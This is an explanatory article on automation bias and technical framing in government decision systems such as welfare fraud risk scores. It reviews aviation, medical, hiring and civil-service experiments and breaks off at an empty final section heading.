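# Automation bias and the technical framing of harm in government decision systems

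## What are administrative decision systems, automation bias and technical framing?

An administrative decision system is software that makes, recommends or prepares a public body's decision about a person. Welfare offices and tax authorities use such systems to calculate payments, rank people and select cases for review. Suppose a caseworker in a city welfare office opens a new application and sees a risk score of 0.61. The office investigates every application that scores above 0.56, so the caseworker passes the file to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the claimant to a meeting and visit their home.

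The caseworker is imaginary, but the cut-off and the investigators' powers come from Amsterdam's Smart Check, a scoring model that the city tested on live welfare applications in the summer of 2023. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model and its results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Two separate things can go wrong in that office. The caseworker may show automation bias by trusting the score and never reading the pay slips further down the file. The city may engage in technical framing by treating "high risk" as a fact about the claimant, although somebody at the city chose the score at which high risk begins. Public debate often confuses the two, but they need different evidence and remedies.

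### Kinds of system

The simplest kind of administrative decision system calculates a result from fixed rules. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automated Decision-making* (2025), gives the example of a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Dutch child benefit runs on similar software, which changes the payment when a child turns six or twelve without an official handling the file. Fixed rules can still be hard to trace. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that even IT experts could not isolate the rules in the child benefit and income tax systems, because the agencies had been adding to the old code for years.

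In a points-based scoring system, designers assign points to facts about a person, such as a long period of unemployment or a disability, and the total determines the person's category. A spreadsheet can do the calculation. Poland used a formula of this type to profile unemployed people. Digital Government Hub's *Equitable AI in Government* (2024) treats tools with fixed rules and static categories as a separate type from predictive systems.

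In a statistical risk model, the weights come from past cases. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained one such model for *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. Rotterdam had used it between 2017 and 2021 to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The model used 315 facts about each person, including caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It combined the results of 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions, into a score between 0 and 1. The city had trained it on people it had already investigated and labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", so nobody at the city had to specify how much each fact should count. This also meant that the model could learn only from people whom earlier investigators had chosen to look at.

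Language-model assistants are the newest kind of decision system. They produce text, such as a summary of a claimant's file or an answer to an officer who asks what to do next. They may not use a score or a cut-off, but an omission from a summary can matter as much as a high score would. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes both uses under Canada's rules for automated decisions, but excludes chatbots that only point the public to government websites.

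Any of these can decide or recommend. A system decides when its output takes effect without an official's agreement. The Dutch child benefit computer settled 77 percent of applications this way in 2014, and the tax authority's computers settle about 90 percent of 11 million yearly returns. A system recommends when an official must act on its output before it takes effect. Canada's directive covers both, including systems that only supply a score to the officer who makes the final decision.

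A recommendation can become a decision in practice while the official procedure stays the same. By the early 1980s, Dutch officials who were formally responsible for assessing student grants did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. The wording of official descriptions also needs care. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, Rotterdam states that its model does not determine whether someone receives benefits lawfully. But the model did help determine whom the city called in for an investigation interview, and that selection is already a decision for the person called in.

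### From the front desk to the software

Canada's guide excludes programs that only automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, on the grounds that they don't replace judgment. This reasoning fits an age limit better than it fits much else that looks like calculation. When designers turned the Dutch rules on students' travel expenses into code, they had to decide what the rules meant, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation.

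Front-desk staff used to do this kind of interpretation. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Lipsky described the staff of schools, police departments and welfare offices as having "wide discretion over the dispensation of benefits or the allocation of public sanctions". He called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that their routines and shortcuts effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

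Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how automation reduced officials' discretion in two Dutch agencies. Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of their applicants. They guessed at the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave girls less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes, and one head of department refused a student he had seen arrive by car. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each automated step required standard inputs from the step before it, which left officials less room for judgment. A 1986 law then set detailed rules for the assessment, and clerks typed in forms while the computer made the award. An official assessed the application only if the student objected. Later, students entered their own data, and the clerks' jobs began to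 disappear.

The handling of speeding fines changed in the same way, but in a single step. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends out a fixed fine, and the law no longer allows a reduction for a missing sign.

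Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who build the software. These system-level bureaucrats choose definitions, give vague terms a precise meaning and link one agency's data to another's. They never meet a claimant, and one of their choices can decide thousands of cases. Zouridis and colleagues later added data analysts to the group, since analysts look for the patterns that mark a case as suspicious.

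The change has advantages. A computer is not influenced by seeing who came by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies that found better legal quality where expert systems fully supported decisions. But the change also reduces flexibility. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, points out that a front-line official could soften a rule for one person, whereas softening a coded rule requires redesigning the system. Corrections can also be hard to make. In the Dutch benefit and tax systems, an agency that withdrew a decision could not always delete its code from the record and had to add a note that the decision was wrong, even though other agencies draw on the same data.

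The extent to which discretion has moved is open to dispute. Jorna and Wagenaar, whose 2007 study Zouridis and colleagues discuss, found that operational staff in such agencies still had room to interpret, and concluded that computers had concealed discretion rather than shifted it. Staff who enter data can sometimes shade it to get the result they want. Ministers and senior managers also keep formal authority over what the engineers propose. The thesis rests largely on Dutch agencies that process huge numbers of similar cases under detailed law, and it was proposed only for agencies of that type, not for schools or social work.

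### Two claims that need separate evidence

Automation bias means following an automated output, or relying on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other available information. In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, the psychologist Skitka distinguished two errors that result. A commission error is acting on a wrong output although other evidence contradicts it. For example, a caseworker might open an investigation because of a fraud flag for undeclared income, even though a letter on file explains the income. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A caseworker might approve a plainly wrong payment with a low score because no warning appeared.

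By definition, automation bias requires other information that the official could check. A caseworker who receives only a score, with no reasons or case file, has nothing to compare it with, so acting on it is not automation bias. Agreeing with the system does not prove bias either, since a caseworker may read everything and still agree. The bias is therefore hard to observe in practice, because agencies usually record what officials did but seldom what they read.

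The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. People sometimes make the opposite error and reject algorithmic advice that would have improved their decisions, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. They may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype of the person the decision is about. This pattern is called selective adherence, and an average across all cases can hide it.

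Technical framing occurs when an institution presents a policy choice, or the harm it causes, as a neutral result of how a system works. Rotterdam, for example, ranked its welfare recipients by score and referred people from the top 10 percent for investigation, on average about 1,000 a year. Its code labelled that top tenth "high risk", but the number of people with that label depended on where the city set the cutoff. Just as many would have been labelled high risk if every recipient had been honest. If the city had hired more investigators and moved the cutoff to 20 percent, it would have labelled twice as many people high risk without learning anything new about them.

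Someone always chooses the threshold, the score at which an agency treats a person differently. This is an ordinary part of governing, and an agency can do it openly. The fixed Dutch speeding fine is harsh on a driver who never saw a sign, but the law sets it and anyone can argue against the law. Technical framing occurs when an agency describes the result of such a choice as something the system found. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns Australian agencies against similar thinking, reminding them that automation is "not purely an IT project" and telling them to include lawyers and policy staff on the team.

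Technical framing can therefore occur without automation bias. When a computer settles a tax return by itself, no official is there to over-rely on it, yet the agency may still pass off a contestable reading of the law as a calculation. Technical framing is also possible in an office of diligent caseworkers, who can check the facts in a file but cannot learn from it whether 0.56 was a fair threshold. Automation bias can likewise occur without technical framing. An agency may publish its threshold and defend it as a political decision, while its staff accept every flag without checking it.

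Researchers can use experiments to find out whether individuals defer to machines, but to find out how an agency presents its choices, they need design documents, letters to claimants, court rulings and ministers' statements.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 commit fraud. Its system correctly flags 80 percent of those who commit fraud and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other claimants.

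| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Did not | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The 4,950 are false positives, people whom the system flags wrongly. They make up 4,950 of 5,750 flags, so about 86 percent of flagged people are innocent. The 5 percent error rate sounds small, but it applies to 99,000 people, while the 80 percent success rate applies to only 1,000. In general, if a share *p* of claimants commit fraud, the system catches a share *s* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

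innocent share of flags = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. With 10,000 frauds among the 100,000 and the same error rates, the share of flagged people who are innocent drops to 36 percent. A model that looks good where wrongdoing is common can therefore perform poorly where it is rare. In Amsterdam's training data, more than half of the cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while the city's staff had flagged only around 7 percent of people in their ordinary work. The city had wanted fewer investigations but mostly got more, and Lighthouse Reports concluded that the pilot's threshold was too low.

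Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had a similar problem on a much larger scale. A pilot of its housing benefit model suggested that two-thirds of high-risk cases involved a wrong payment, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). But over three years of real use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, The Guardian reported in *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). These figures count honest mistakes as well as fraud, so they are not directly comparable with the invented agency's 86 percent.

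If a human reviewer checks each flag before an investigation begins, the number of innocent people left under suspicion depends on how many wrong flags the reviewer clears. Assuming for simplicity that no reviewer clears a real fraud, one who clears 90 percent of the wrong flags leaves 495 innocent people under suspicion, and one who clears 20 percent leaves 3,960. That difference of 3,465 people is why it matters whether officials defer to scores. Automation bias could cause such a gap, but so could a caseload that allows two minutes per file, or a manager who demands written reasons only for an override (a decision that departs from the recommendation). Neither reviewer finds any of the 200 missed frauds, because reviewers see only flagged files.

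The agency could also raise the threshold. Suppose the system then wrongly flags 2.5 percent of honest claimants and catches 70 percent of frauds. Wrong flags fall from 4,950 to 2,475 and 100 more frauds get through, or about 25 fewer wrong flags for each additional fraud missed.

Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the cost of a missed fraud and on what happens to the person flagged. In Rotterdam, some referrals led to a check of documents, and others to home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Dedyaev proposes judging welfare systems by who bears the burden of false positives, the state or the recipient. A data scientist can calculate the trade-off at every threshold, but somebody still has to choose one, and even the reviewer who clears 90 percent of the wrong flags has no say in that choice.

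## What did the experiments that established automation bias find?

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Investigators had traced many accidents to human error, so airlines and safety agencies pushed for computers that would plan routes, monitor the engines and alert pilots when something failed. In the 1990s Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, began to test whether these computers also caused a new kind of error. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for relying on automation too much, "disuse" for neglecting automation that would help, and "abuse" for designers or managers automating a task without regard for the people who will work with the result. Automation bias is a form of misuse. Most of the experiments test for misuse or disuse, and very few test for abuse, because participants never decide what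 the machine does.

### An imperfect aid in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated flight with and without an automated aid. According to Skitka's report for NASA, eighty undergraduates each sat alone at a screen and used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and another whenever a gauge drifted into its red zone. Half of the students had the aid, which announced these events and recommended a response.

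Each student faced 100 events over eight trials, and the aid failed on 12 of them. It gave no prompt on six and, on the other six, recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenter had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always right, so anyone who checked them could find the correct answer.

Students with the aid made omission errors on an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, a commission error rate of 65 percent, and 23 percent of these students followed all six.

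The aid nevertheless helped. The table gives the average number of correct responses. Most of the figures come from Skitka's report, and the rest were calculated from them by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 on which it gave no prompt | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which it was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

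In the 1999 article, Skitka and colleagues say in their summary that people without automation performed better. That is true for the 12 events on which the aid failed, but over the whole session the students with the aid did better by five events. A welfare agency could use the same data to argue for or against an imperfect system, depending on which result it quoted.

A student who obeyed every prompt and never looked at an instrument would have scored 88. The aided students in the bottom row averaged 88.67, so they did barely better than they would have by following the prompts alone, even though they had instruments that were always right.

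### Pilots, partners and accountability

Because undergraduates working for course credit may not care much about a simulated aircraft, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials. They published the results in 1998. The pilots made omission and commission errors too. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only in a later analysis, so it may just mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

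The pilots also tended to remember cues that had never appeared. When they explained a decision afterwards, they described evidence they would have expected to see. If officials do the same, their honest statements that they checked a file are weak evidence that they did.

Accountability worked better in a later student experiment. Goddard's 2012 thesis on decision support for prescribing reports that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick lowered error rates in 2000 by making participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Telling participants that they were responsible for the decision did not make them check more, although those who checked more chose better applicants.

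How much people rely on a decision aid may depend on what they have to answer for. Goddard describes an experiment by Gomaa in which 118 audit practitioners relied more on an aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high, even as their confidence in their own judgments fell. Following the aid was easier to defend, and an official who expects a manager to ask why they departed from the score is in much the same position.

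Skitka ran the flight task again with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, in which a "co-pilot" shared the monitoring. The pairs did no better than the individuals. On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment tested the effect of a busy colleague rather than a dedicated checker. Instructions to verify every recommendation had no significant effect. Explicit teaching about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 but did not reduce omission errors.

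### Why people follow a wrong aid

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey discuss several causes of automation bias. People save mental effort by using the machine's answer as a shortcut. They may believe its analysis is better than their own. They may also treat it as a colleague who shares the work and do less themselves, as people often do in groups. Parasuraman and Manzey connect these causes through attention, since people handling several tasks have less of it left for checking. They found the problem among experts as well as novices.

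People could make a commission error because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they look and then discount it. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft with a damaged engine. The computer told them to shut down engine 1, while the gauges pointed to engine 2. They made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On average they showed no preference for the computer and generally chose whichever source was more reliable. A version about a car with an oil warning gave the same average result.

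Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had failed to look. This is plausible, but the scenarios removed most of what makes looking hard. The students had no joystick to manage and could read both reliabilities on the page. The evidence from the 2000 experiment was more mixed. Goddard reports that people made commission errors there partly because they failed to take information into account and partly because they believed the aid's judgment was superior.

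Exaggerated trust does not explain the original results very well. The aided students underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 percent of events when it caught 94 percent, but they still followed it when it was wrong. Students who made more commission errors tended to agree more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" (a correlation of 0.66) and that it made them more accurate (0.59). But these correlations come from only 39 people, who answered a questionnaire after the session, and some may have come up with these explanations afterwards.

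Divided attention also matters less than the cockpit studies suggested. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found automation bias among people with only one task, usually a diagnosis, when the machine's answer was complicated to verify. They attribute the bias to mental load in general, not just multitasking. The findings are therefore more relevant to a welfare office, where a caseworker may have a single file open but need to reconcile twenty documents in it.

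### The size of the effect in medicine

Medical experiments provide the best estimates outside aviation. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies from several fields and pooled the results of a few clinical ones. Wrong advice from a decision support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice (risk ratio 1.26, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). If doctors working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, doctors given wrong advice would get about 25 wrong. The pooled figure covers only a small part of the literature, and Lyell and Coiera complain that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

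Single experiments can produce far larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

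These falls are measured against mammograms with a correct suggestion, which may have helped the radiologists, so they may overstate the harm compared with using no AI. The radiologists had also just seen the product get ten out of ten right, so it was not foolish to give weight to its eleventh suggestion.

### When is following the machine a mistake?

Anyone who follows a usually correct adviser will sometimes follow it into an error. To call this over-reliance, a researcher needs to know what a sensible person would have done with the same information. Let *E* stand for all the evidence available about a case, including the machine's answer and what is known about its accuracy. A person who only wants to be right should follow the machine when

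P(machine is right | *E*) > P(own answer is right | *E*).

Over-reliance means following the machine when the inequality points the other way. Under-reliance means rejecting the machine when the inequality holds.

Suppose a caseworker has to decide whether claimants have undeclared income. The system is right in 90 cases out of 100, the caseworker's own reading is right in 80, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26 cases, with the system right in 18 and the caseworker right in 8. Without other information, the system has a 69 percent chance of being right in any disagreement, so the caseworker should follow it every time. This cuts wrong decisions from 20 to 10, but the caseworker gives up a correct answer in 8 cases.

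Suppose one of the disputed files contains an employer's letter explaining the income, and such letters are five times as common when the system is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the system is right then fall from 18:8 to 18:40, a probability of about 31 percent. A caseworker who reads the letter and still follows the system is over-relying on the system.

Researchers often use simpler measures, which can give very different answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice on German listings, counts every case in which a participant follows wrong advice as "detrimental adherence". By that count, the caseworker without any letters makes 10 errors of reliance, including two in cases they would have got wrong anyway. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), participants decide before and after seeing the advice, and over-reliance means changing a correct answer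 to a wrong one. This stricter measure gives 8 errors. By the rational standard there are none, because no better policy was available.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, adopts a definition based on whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) objects that such definitions lack a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It proposes separating how often people follow the machine from how well they distinguish good advice from bad, and comparing their results with the expected payoff of a rational person facing the same task. This is more demanding because the researcher has to work out how much the available evidence could improve decisions. It is harder still in a working agency, because officials who see a score when they open the file leave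 no record of what they would have decided without it.

The flight experiment passes this test better than most. The students knew that their instruments were infallible, so anyone who saw a gauge contradict the aid had no good reason to follow the aid. The aided students tracked the target no better than the others, so if they saved any attention for the joystick by not checking the gauges, it did not improve their tracking.

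### Better machines and less checking

Checking takes effort, and a person may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this choice for a recruiter who sees a machine's score for each candidate. A full check always reveals the truth but takes effort equivalent to *C*, where a correct decision is worth 1. The recruiter therefore checks only if the probability that the candidate is good, given the score, lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Outside that range, the score is clear enough for the recruiter to accept it without checking.

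A more accurate machine gives more of these clear signals, so the recruiter checks less, which can make the final decisions worse. If *C* = 0.1 and half of the candidates are good, Dell'Acqua's formulas imply that a recruiter using a machine that would be wrong 25 percent of the time on its own checks 80 candidates in 100 and makes 1 mistake. With a machine that would be wrong only 12.5 percent of the time, the recruiter checks about 41 and makes 1.6 mistakes. With a perfect machine there are no mistakes, so the problem arises when the machine is good enough to discourage checking but not good enough to be used without it.

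The recruiter in this example is acting rationally, because the combined loss from effort and mistakes falls from 9 to about 5.6 per 100 candidates. But the recruiter saves the effort, while the extra mistakes harm candidates. The same is true in a welfare office, where the caseworker spends the time on checking and the claimant suffers most from an error.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. They judged the candidates' mathematical ability, for which Dell'Acqua had objective test scores. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had a perfect AI, a good one or a weaker one, and knew which. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the weaker AI. They also spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to select the recommended candidate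 automatically.

Experienced recruiters drove this result. They learned to improve on a weak AI's advice as they went along, but their interventions made things worse when the AI was perfect. The experiment therefore contains both errors. People checked a good AI too little and were too confident in overruling a perfect one. This shows that a system's accuracy in testing is a poor guide to the accuracy of the decisions people make with it, but it does not show that agencies should buy bad software.

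### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Other experiments seem to contradict the idea of automation bias. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well students would do in a business programme. Participants could tie their pay to their own forecasts or to those of a statistical model. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecasters. People seemed to forgive their own mistakes more readily than the model's.

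*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from other people. Participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received the advice and could revise their answer. National security experts, by contrast, made little use of the advice, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

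Differences between the experiments could explain much of the conflict in their results. Dietvorst and colleagues let people see the model fail, then made them choose between it and a human forecaster. Logg and colleagues mostly gave no feedback and let people adjust their estimates part of the way toward the advice. Older research on automation also suggests that seeing errors can lower trust and reliance. Goddard describes a study by Muir in which any sign of incompetence reduced operators' trust, even if it didn't affect the system's overall performance. Another study Goddard describes, by Sanchez, suggested that people rely less on a system that makes frequent, random errors than on one that has been reliable for a long time. But the evidence on whether a first failure reduces reliance is mixed.

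This matters for government because officials seldom learn the outcome of their decisions. If a system wrongly flags a claimant and the caseworker refuses the claim, the caseworker may never hear that the flag was wrong. That caseworker is more like the participants in the experiments of Logg and colleagues. A caseworker who regularly deals with wrongly flagged claimants is closer to the participants of Dietvorst and colleagues, and may start to ignore correct flags too. Dell'Acqua notes that this aversion can help, since people who underrate a machine keep checking it.

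### Experiments with language models

A language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

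The physicians with flawless recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with flawless recommendations and 76.1 percent with flawed ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

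These physicians still deferred to bad advice after their training, but the trial cannot show how much the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Every group also used ChatGPT, so the 14 points measure how much lower scores were with bad advice than with perfect advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians, in which showing accuracy ratings beside the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points. This suggests that some of the deference depends on how the advice is displayed.

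Both trials planted errors in half of the cases. This is an efficient way to study how people respond to errors, but a working system that failed so often would soon lose its users' trust. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, though if Dell'Acqua is right, people would be less likely to catch each one.

It is still unclear whether fluent language makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Effort seems to matter with AI as it did with older machines. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

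*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could answer a question or suspend judgment. When they had access to advice from a language model, they almost stopped saying "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. They gave more incorrect answers and felt more confident about them. Paying participants for accuracy made them consult the AI less and suspend judgment somewhat more often, but it removed only part of the effect.

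These participants lost accuracy and also the uncertainty that would have prompted them to check. Officials who know they are unsure can ask the claimant for another document or pass the file to a colleague, but they have no reason to do either once they have accepted a confident wrong answer.

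## Do officials trust an algorithm more than a human expert?

Few of the participants in those experiments worked for a government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, began a series of survey experiments in the Netherlands about a decision that a public body might have to make. Participants chose which of three teachers a school should dismiss. One teacher had a low score for predicted performance, but a written evaluation contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that human experts had.

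In the first study, with 605 participants, 11.5 percent of those who saw the algorithm's score dismissed the low-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9 percent of those who saw the experts' score. If participants had chosen at random, a third would have dismissed that teacher. Most participants in both groups evidently gave the written evaluation more weight than the score.

The second study, with 904 participants, again found no significant difference between the algorithm and the experts. The researchers also varied the ethnic background of the low-scoring teacher. Participants followed the score 12.3 percent of the time when that teacher was Moroccan-Dutch and 8.6 percent when the teacher was Dutch. This looks like selective adherence, in which people are more likely to follow a score that fits a stereotype.

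The study gives little evidence, however, that an algorithm makes people more willing to act on a stereotype. If the two groups were equal in size, the gap between them comes to about 17 people. It is statistically significant in a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the direction the researchers predicted (p = 0.042), but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.083). Most of the gap also came from participants who thought that human experts had produced the score.

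Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. In this group, 4.8 percent followed the algorithm and 8.6 percent followed the experts. The ethnic pattern also reversed, with a low score counting less against a Moroccan-Dutch teacher than against a Dutch one. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. That would explain both results, but no similar group of civil servants had taken the survey before the scandal, so the results may instead reflect differences between civil servants and the participants in the earlier studies.

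### What the null result leaves open

The first study was too small to rule out a moderate preference for algorithms. Assuming groups of equal size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5.5 points in favour of the experts to 4.7 points in favour of the algorithm. The third study is more informative. If its groups were also equal in size, chance would seldom produce a gap as large as that between 4.8 and 8.6 percent. Dutch civil servants seem to have trusted an algorithm less than they trusted experts, at least in the months after the scandal.

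But all three studies compared two sources of advice, and none had a group that received no score, so they can't show how much the score itself affected decisions. Suppose 5 percent of participants would have dismissed the same teacher without seeing a score. Then a score from either source would have led about another 7 percent to dismiss a teacher with a good evaluation, and the comparison between sources would still have found no difference. If 12 percent would have dismissed that teacher anyway, the score had no effect. To the dismissed teacher, it matters little whether people defer to machines in particular or to anything that looks like a measurement.

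The ethnic gap in the second study has the same problem. A participant with a prejudice against Moroccan-Dutch teachers might have dismissed that teacher even without a score, which would be ordinary discrimination rather than selective use of advice.

Other laboratory studies have measured the effect of advice more directly, and they mostly find it modest. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of algorithms in judicial decisions, describes an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen, people with algorithmic advice made more accurate predictions than those without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

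These results are much lower than in Skitka's simulated cockpit, where students followed 65 percent of wrong recommendations. One likely reason is that the students had to look away from a demanding task to find the contrary evidence, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed it to their participants directly. A survey mainly tests what people do after seeing the evidence, so both results could hold for the same official. For example, a caseworker might sensibly disregard a fraud score after reading an employer's letter that contradicts it, but might not open the letter on a busier day.

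The survey also had no caseload, deadline or supervisor. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes a worry among ethicists that officials will over-rely on algorithms because they fear punishment for departing from the advice. Survey participants faced no such punishment for sparing an imaginary teacher. Reliance may also depend on the participant's role in the experiment. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Low average reliance therefore does not guarantee that people will catch the errors that matter most.

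### Fair and discriminatory advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that did include people who received no advice. The study, conducted for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most were not government officials, but many officials make similar choices between applicants.

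The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. To simulate doing a job, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate repaying a loan, they received experimental money, which tripled in value, and decided how much of it to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

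Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed. One group decided alone, and the others saw grades from either the fair AI or the generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed its AI as often as the other group followed the fair AI.

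When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The Commission's public summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), says that people were just as likely to follow either kind of AI, but does not mention how weakly they followed both.

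The AI systems influenced professionals only weakly, but still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. A system could therefore change which group loses out even if staff disagree with it nearly half the time, a level of disagreement that an agency might take as evidence of effective oversight.

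The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. Thirteen volunteers are not a representative sample of the profession, but their answers suggest that a person's willingness to challenge discriminatory advice depends partly on what the organisation appears to want.

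### Police officers and an escape route

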